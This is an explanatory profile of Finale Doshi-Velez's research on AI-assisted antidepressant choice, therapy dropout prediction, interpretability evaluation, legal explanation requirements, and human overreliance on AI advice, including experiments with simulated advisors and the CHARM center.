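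The sample is also a reason for caution, because some participants may have clicked through without considering their answers. The researchers recruited through social media over two days and paid each participant a $20 gift card. The average choice scored below what the specialists considered fair. Participants who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, about the rate expected from picking at random among 24 drugs, while those with no familiarity chose it 34% of the time. Yet participants more familiar with machine learning tended to rate the advice as more helpful.

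*Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) criticizes studies in which a user can only accept or reject an AI system's answer. It counts the experiment among the influential studies of this kind and includes some of its authors' own work in the criticism. It argues that much of what doctors need from AI tools doesn't fit this format.

### What the doctors asked for

The team had begun to reach a similar conclusion by talking to doctors. For *Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions*, Jacobs, He and colleagues (2021) showed prototypes to 14 primary care providers at one academic medical center. Ten were interviewed in the first round and eight in the second, including four from the first. Each 30-minute session took place over Zoom and used an invented patient.

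The first prototype showed two predictions, the stability score from the 2020 study and the risk that the patient would soon stop treatment. The team had modeled that risk in Pradier, McCoy and colleagues (2020), *Predicting treatment dropout after antidepressant initiation*. The providers liked the dropout score because they knew they could respond to a high one by calling the patient sooner, starting with a lower dose, or adding therapy. They found the stability score less useful. One worried that a patient who looked stable on the screen might be suffering side effects at home and not call.

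The providers found charts of the features behind each prediction random and unhelpful. Primary care appointments in the United States last about 20 minutes, so providers had no time to decide again with each patient whether to trust the software. They wanted to decide once, based on clinical trials and their colleagues' experience. The designers replaced the charts with a link to information on how the model had been validated.

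The providers also wanted to use the tool with the patient. They described choosing an antidepressant as a joint decision, since a patient might accept one side effect to avoid another. The record does not include such preferences, so the second prototype let providers add or remove conditions and see how the recommended drugs changed. One provider asked for a printable handout for the patient.

Providers welcomed explanations more when the software's output differed from what they expected. One was puzzled when it predicted a high dropout risk for a seemingly ordinary, healthy, middle-aged woman. When surprised like this, most providers set the recommendation aside. Jacobs and colleagues propose offering explanations only on request and using them to show where and why a recommendation departs from the usual guidelines.

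### "The wrong problem"

Krzysztof Gajos, a Harvard computer scientist who worked on both studies, told Boles in a November 2026 interview that he and Doshi-Velez had taken several years to realize they were solving the wrong problem. Her system could suggest drugs for patients whose earlier ones had failed, but it did not make doctors more accurate, and the doctors realized that it was "taking their eyes off the patient." They needed a patient who understood the options and was invested in the treatment. Gajos concluded that the better use of technology was to help doctors and patients have a good conversation.

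The experiment supports his point about accuracy, though only for simulated advice. It did not test suggestions from Doshi-Velez's own system, and the 2020 study gives little reason to think they would have led to much better drug choices. The interviews support the emphasis on conversation, since the providers brought up patients' preferences themselves. The claim about attention rests on Gajos's account. Neither study involved a real patient or measured where a doctor was looking, and the nearest published evidence is the providers' complaint about time. Neither study examined whether more invested patients recover better.

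### Predicting who leaves therapy

Doshi-Velez and Perlis still work with records of depression, but their latest study concerns talking therapy. They wrote *Identifying Patients at Risk for Psychotherapy Dropout in Community Settings* with Benjamin Giber, Nili Solomonov and others, and it appeared in *JAMA Network Open* in 2026. Predicting who will leave therapy is closer to the dropout score that the primary care providers had liked than to choosing a drug.

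The preprint *Predictors of dropout from psychotherapy in community settings* uses data from hospitals and clinics in Massachusetts between 2008 and 2022. From 423,636 people with depression, it includes the 40,732 who had at least one session of individual therapy and other visits in the year before and the year after. García (2026) explains in *La mayoría de los abandonos de la psicoterapia se produce en las primeras sesiones* that patients counted as dropouts if they had one to three sessions within a month and none in the next five months. By this definition, 11,571 patients, or 28.4%, dropped out, most of them after the first session.

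The better model had an AUC of 0.66, about the same as the best antidepressant model six years earlier. Patients were less likely to drop out if they had already had a psychiatric evaluation, group therapy or other contact with mental health services. They were more likely to drop out after a medical admission or if they had a mental disorder caused by a physical condition. White and non-Hispanic patients dropped out less often.

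The researchers suggest that a brief early contact may help prevent dropout, and that hospitals could offer short interventions on medical wards. But people who have sought help before may already be more willing to continue. The definition of dropout also includes patients who felt better after three sessions and those who moved to a private therapist outside the hospital network. Requiring a later visit excludes people who left the network altogether, but it doesn't show why the others stopped therapy.

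## The DtAK lab: members, interpretability research and the CHARM center

The antidepressant and therapy studies came out of the DtAK lab, whose three technical areas are probabilistic modeling, decision-making under uncertainty, and interpretability. Doshi-Velez has rewritten the descriptions of all three in the past few years.

In an older version of her home page, Doshi-Velez described the lab as using probabilistic methods for decisions that involve people and AI. The page is undated but has a notice about her Wednesday office hour on October 23, which fits 2024. Most of the questions on it are statistical, such as how to find good policies from batches of data. Interpretability shares a heading with "statistical methods for validation." The DtAK lab has used nearly the same text on its own site.

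In the current version, Doshi-Velez puts decision-making first and probabilistic modeling last. She asks how to improve the decisions a person and an AI system make together, rather than the system's alone. She also asks how to ensure that help with a narrow task, such as choosing a drug, serves a larger goal, such as being healthy and having some control over one's health. Interpretability now shares a heading with "interaction," and one of its aims is to keep users engaged and in control. She mentions learning treatment policies from records in only one sentence, about past efforts.

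The lab's methods have changed less than its description, and Doshi-Velez's entry on CHARM's *People* page still begins with probabilistic methods. The newer applications can also produce disappointing results. The title of a 2026 paper she co-authored describes data from consumer wearables as having "limited utility" for predicting substance use and craving.

### Members

By spring 2021, three graduate students and four postdocs had left the lab, according to Doshi-Velez's CV. Michael Hughes was the first author of the antidepressant prediction study and worked with Andrew Ross on *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), which describes a method for constraining a model's explanations during training. Omer Gottesman worked on using records of past treatment to estimate how well a new policy would do. In a 2020 paper, Gottesman and colleagues highlighted the recorded events that most influenced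 such an estimate, so that experts could inspect them.

Sonali Parbhoo worked on choosing HIV drugs, and Weiwei Pan on models with hidden variables. Both have kept working with Doshi-Velez. CHARM's publication list includes a 2026 paper with Parbhoo on learning from demonstrations and a 2025 paper with Pan on trade-offs between desirable properties of explanations.

### "You'll know it when you see it"

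In 2015, Been Kim, Julie Shah and Doshi-Velez published a method for finding interpretable features in data. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that their field had no agreed way to tell whether such methods worked. Some researchers built a system and assumed that if it was useful for a practical task, people must be able to interpret it. Others declared a type of model interpretable, such as a short list of rules, and looked for the best model of that type. Both groups largely relied on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it."

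Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this approach was reasonable, since people are the right judges of what people understand. But it gave researchers no way to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few examples, or to determine whether different applications need different explanations.

They also argued that many systems need no explanation. Software that sorts mail by postal code doesn't need one, and neither does a system for avoiding aircraft collisions if engineers have studied the problem well enough to trust it. Interpretability matters when a problem is incompletely specified, meaning that nobody has written down everything the system should achieve. One of their examples is a clinical program that optimizes cholesterol control without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment. The program may do very well by its own measure, so an explanation might reveal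 the omission when its score would not.

This differs from ordinary uncertainty. Engineers can calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is, but nobody can do that for a goal left out of the program.

The paper sorts tests of interpretability into three kinds:

| Test | People and task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users, real task | Doctors diagnose patients with the system's help |
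| Human-grounded | Any people, simplified task | Volunteers read an explanation and predict the system's output |
| Functionally grounded | No people, formal proxy | Researchers make a model more accurate while keeping it a small decision tree |

Tests without people are cheap, but they show little without earlier evidence that people can use the kind of model being tested, such as a small decision tree. Tests with real users are the most convincing and the most expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept a compromise in which experts do a shortened version of their work, as clinicians did with invented patients in the 2021 experiment. Their main advice is to match the test to the claim. Someone who says a system helps doctors should test it with doctors, or at least with people doing a closely related task.

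Their most ambitious proposal was a large table of real tasks and methods, with each cell showing how well a method helped people with a task. They admitted that filling it would be expensive, because each cell would need its own evaluation in a real application. Researchers could then use machine learning to find what the successful combinations had in common.

### Recipes for aliens

The lab ran its own human-grounded test in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which studied decision sets, or lists of if-then rules. One rule was, in effect, to recommend dairy or vegetables if the weather is rainy and the alien is grumpy, or if the alien is calm. The researchers chose aliens so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Kim and the Harvard psychologist Sam Gershman were among the co-authors.

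The researchers wrote the rules by hand and varied their complexity in three ways:

- length, from two to ten rules, with two or five items in each conclusion
- new concepts, from one to five, either defined separately under a name or spelled out inside the rules
- repetition, with each condition appearing two to five times

The team ran six experiments, testing each kind of complexity in a recipe version and a medical version. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or say whether a changed observation would make a difference. The team recruited 900 people online, 150 per experiment, and analyzed the answers of 367. Nearly all the others had failed the practice questions.

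New concepts slowed people down most, by around 20 seconds overall. Greater length added around 10 seconds, and repetition added a few at most. In the statistical analysis, each new concept added about six seconds and each extra line about one. People answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept instead of defining it separately. This was surprising because programmers and teachers usually recommend breaking complicated ideas into named parts. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan.

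Complexity had no clear effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to prioritize accuracy over speed, so any difficulty probably slowed their responses. The paper reports the effect of length inconsistently. In the text, the effect is statistically significant only for recipes, but the results table indicates significance for the medical version.

The pattern was the same in both versions, which Lage and colleagues take as a hint of general design principles. I would give that limited weight, because the two versions used different words for the same logical structure. The results also describe only people who could already follow the rules. The conference version of the paper, *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, was a finalist for a best paper award.

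### Explaining a model or building a clearer one

A serious objection to this approach is that it doesn't separate explaining a black box from designing an interpretable model. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Cynthia Rudin and others complain that review papers have "universally failed" to make this distinction. They are criticizing reviews in general, but the criticism fits the 2017 paper, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call a review. Doshi-Velez and Kim want tests that work the same way whether the explanation is the model itself or an account of a black box produced afterward. Rudin had worked with Doshi-Velez on interpretable models made of readable rules.

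A separate explanation can be clear and persuasive but wrong about how a model makes its decisions, which can't happen when the explanation is the set of rules that makes them.

One of the 2017 tests partly addresses the objection. Volunteers predict a system's real output from its explanation, so a false explanation will mislead them and score badly. But Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest asking people which of two explanations is better, and a false one could easily win. The alien experiments could not have detected false explanations either, because the handwritten rules did not describe an actual system.

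Another difficulty is that a good formal proxy for one task may be a poor one for another. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, made user studies part of the search for an accurate and interpretable model. Different proxies seemed to match people's performance on different datasets. This supports the call for testing with people but makes a universal measure of interpretability less likely. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) credits Doshi-Velez and Kim with clarifying the field's definitions and aims, but focuses on how researchers should conduct their studies.

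### What the law should ask for

Later in 2017, in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez proposed a way to check whether an explanation is faithful to the system it describes. She wrote the paper with Mason Kortz of Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic and a working group at the university's Berkman Klein Center. They recommend that, for now, AI systems should have to give explanations where the law would require them of a human. This would keep people from using software to avoid accountability, without requiring explanations from devices such as toasters.

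They find that society generally expects an explanation under three conditions:

- The decision affects someone other than the person who made it. Investors who lose their own money owe nobody an explanation, but a client whose money they lose may deserve one.
- Knowing about a mistake would be useful, for example because the injured person could get compensation.
- There is some reason to suspect a mistake, as when a self-driving car suddenly leaves an empty road.

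These are matters of degree. A serious injury may justify asking for an explanation on weaker evidence of error.

For legal purposes, an explanation should show which factors influenced a particular decision, or whether changing one of them would have changed the result. An investigator can resubmit a loan application with only the applicant's race changed and compare the answers. The company doesn't have to reveal its code, its trade secrets or the system's inner workings, just as human witnesses don't have to describe the activity of their neurons.

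The group treats the program that produces explanations as separate from the AI system. Regulators can then measure how often the two agree, including when the inputs change slightly. They could require agreement in a certain share of cases, or only in some kinds of cases, which would leave companies free to use more complicated reasoning elsewhere.

The group recognizes a weakness in the loan test. Shopping or medical data can reveal a person's age, sex or income, so a system may discriminate without being given the protected category. Companies need to know the category to check for this, and the group wants the law to let them collect it for that purpose alone. Engineers also have to plan ahead, because an investigator can't find out later which data served as a substitute for age if nobody recorded people's ages.

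Explanations also have drawbacks. A company might choose a worse system because it is easier to explain. The group suggested that error statistics might be enough where outcomes are easy to measure, and that a mathematical proof is better still for a few well-defined problems, such as encryption. That February, Doshi-Velez and Kim had expected European law to provide a "right to explanation" by 2018. The group was more cautious, noting that the final regulation required explanations only in very limited contexts.

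Doshi-Velez has stayed involved in policy. According to the Berkman Klein Center, she and the Harvard computer scientist Elena Glassman submitted a comment on AI to the National Institute of Standards and Technology in early 2024, with help from the Cyberlaw Clinic. In April 2025, she and Kortz gave a talk at the center on AI support for normative decisions, which depend on values as well as facts.

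### Finding the people who trust too much

Since the 2021 experiment in which wrong advice misled clinicians, Doshi-Velez and Krzysztof Gajos have worked with Zana Buçinca and Siddharth Swaroop on better ways to give advice. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that a person's rate of overreliance stayed stable during a session, but that personality questionnaires did not reliably predict it.

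Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) measured overreliance directly in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*. Participants had 20 minutes to prescribe medicines to as many sick aliens as possible, using rules much like those in the 2019 experiments. The simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The researchers also added "probe" questions for which they deliberately had the AI give a wrong answer.

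They recruited 207 people for the first experiment and analyzed data from 147. They called the half who followed bad advice most often "overreliers." Two probes, which took about six minutes to reach, were enough to classify people with 92% accuracy. That figure may be slightly too high, since the researchers seem to have measured overreliance over a period that included the probes.

The personalized version gave overreliers advice only when the AI was certain. The others saw advice before answering, except on easy questions where the AI was certain, when they saw it only after giving a first answer. In the second half of the session, overreliers with personalized help scored 4 percentage points above the AI's own accuracy. Those who always saw the advice first scored 3 points below it, but the difference was only marginally significant. In a second experiment, the researchers personalized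 the help right after two probes. This improved overreliers' accuracy and made little difference to everyone else.

The main reason for caution is that the simulated AI was uncertain exactly when it was wrong, so overreliers never saw wrong advice under the personalized policy. That very likely helped them, but real systems can be confident when they are wrong.

### Explaining what people are likely to get wrong

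A person may learn nothing from good advice. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), presented at the CHI conference in 2025, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues attribute this partly to explanations that ignore what the user was already thinking. The primary care providers in the antidepressant project had made a similar point when they asked why a recommendation differed from the usual guidelines.

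Participants chose the best of seven exercises for invented people, such as Natalie, a 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The usual kind of explanation lists everything in favor of Pilates. The contrastive kind compares Pilates with the exercise many people would choose, resistance training, which may build muscle better but does less for flexibility.

The program produces such a comparison in four steps:

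1. It scores each exercise y for a person x with a weighted sum, w · g(x, y). Here g records how well the exercise fits the person's fitness, goals and preferences, and w is the weight of each item.
2. It uses one set of weights learned from an exercise expert to choose its suggestion, and another learned from ordinary people to predict their most likely wrong answer.
3. It compares the two exercises item by item, using the expert's weights, and keeps only the items on which they differ.
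4. It has a language model, GPT-4, turn those items into a short explanation.

The researchers made some of the AI's suggestions wrong, so that it was right 71.4% of the time. They recruited 800 people and analyzed data from 628. Each person answered five questions alone, 14 in one of five conditions, and then five more alone. The table shows scores on the last five questions, adjusted for scores on the first five, and the share of wrong suggestions that people followed.

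| Help on the 14 middle questions | Later score without help | Wrong suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| Usual explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own answer | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with the predicted wrong answer | 47% | 58% |

People learned significantly more from the contrast with a predicted answer than from the usual explanation, and they were about as accurate while they had help. It is less clear that predicting the misconception made the difference, because the advantage over a random alternative was only marginally significant. A contrast with the person's own answer did no better than one with a predicted answer, although the person's own answer should be the ideal basis. People also felt less competent and less free when the AI criticized an answer they had already given.

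None of this reduced overreliance. When the suggestion was wrong, people with help answered correctly 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it. The alternative in the contrastive explanation was also wrong in those cases, so participants were choosing between two wrong options. Buçinca and colleagues tested people right after the exercise, so it is unknown how long the learning lasts. It is also unknown whether experts would learn in the same way.

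These results are relevant to rules based on the assumption that human oversight will reduce errors, such as the European Union's AI Act. Buçinca made that connection after a later study with Gajos that did not involve Doshi-Velez. According to Harvard SEAS, the researchers think oversight could fail unless designers plan how the person and the AI work together.

### CHARM

Doshi-Velez co-founded the CHARM center and leads it with Gajos, Glassman and Hanspeter Pfister, who works on visualization. She and Glassman had already co-written a 2021 paper, with Ross as first author, that tested how well people understood image-generating and similar models by having them reconstruct examples.

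The center's website has no founding date, but CHARM was active by April 23, 2026, when the Harvard computer scientist Barbara Grosz came to discuss AI and society with its members. Its former members include Eura Nofshin, now a postdoctoral researcher at Brown University, and Andrew Lee, now a researcher at the company Goodfire.

CHARM's mission is to create AI tools that expand people's abilities and leave them better prepared for the next challenge. Its researchers want to ask whether a tool made its user more capable, as well as whether it completed the task. In a negotiation, for example, a good summary is only one step. The center also plans to work with outside institutions to turn prototypes into useful products.

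One way to measure this is to take the AI away and test people again, as the exercise experiment did. But that experiment covered a single short session, and CHARM's examples include a patient's health and a student's education, which would take months or years to follow.
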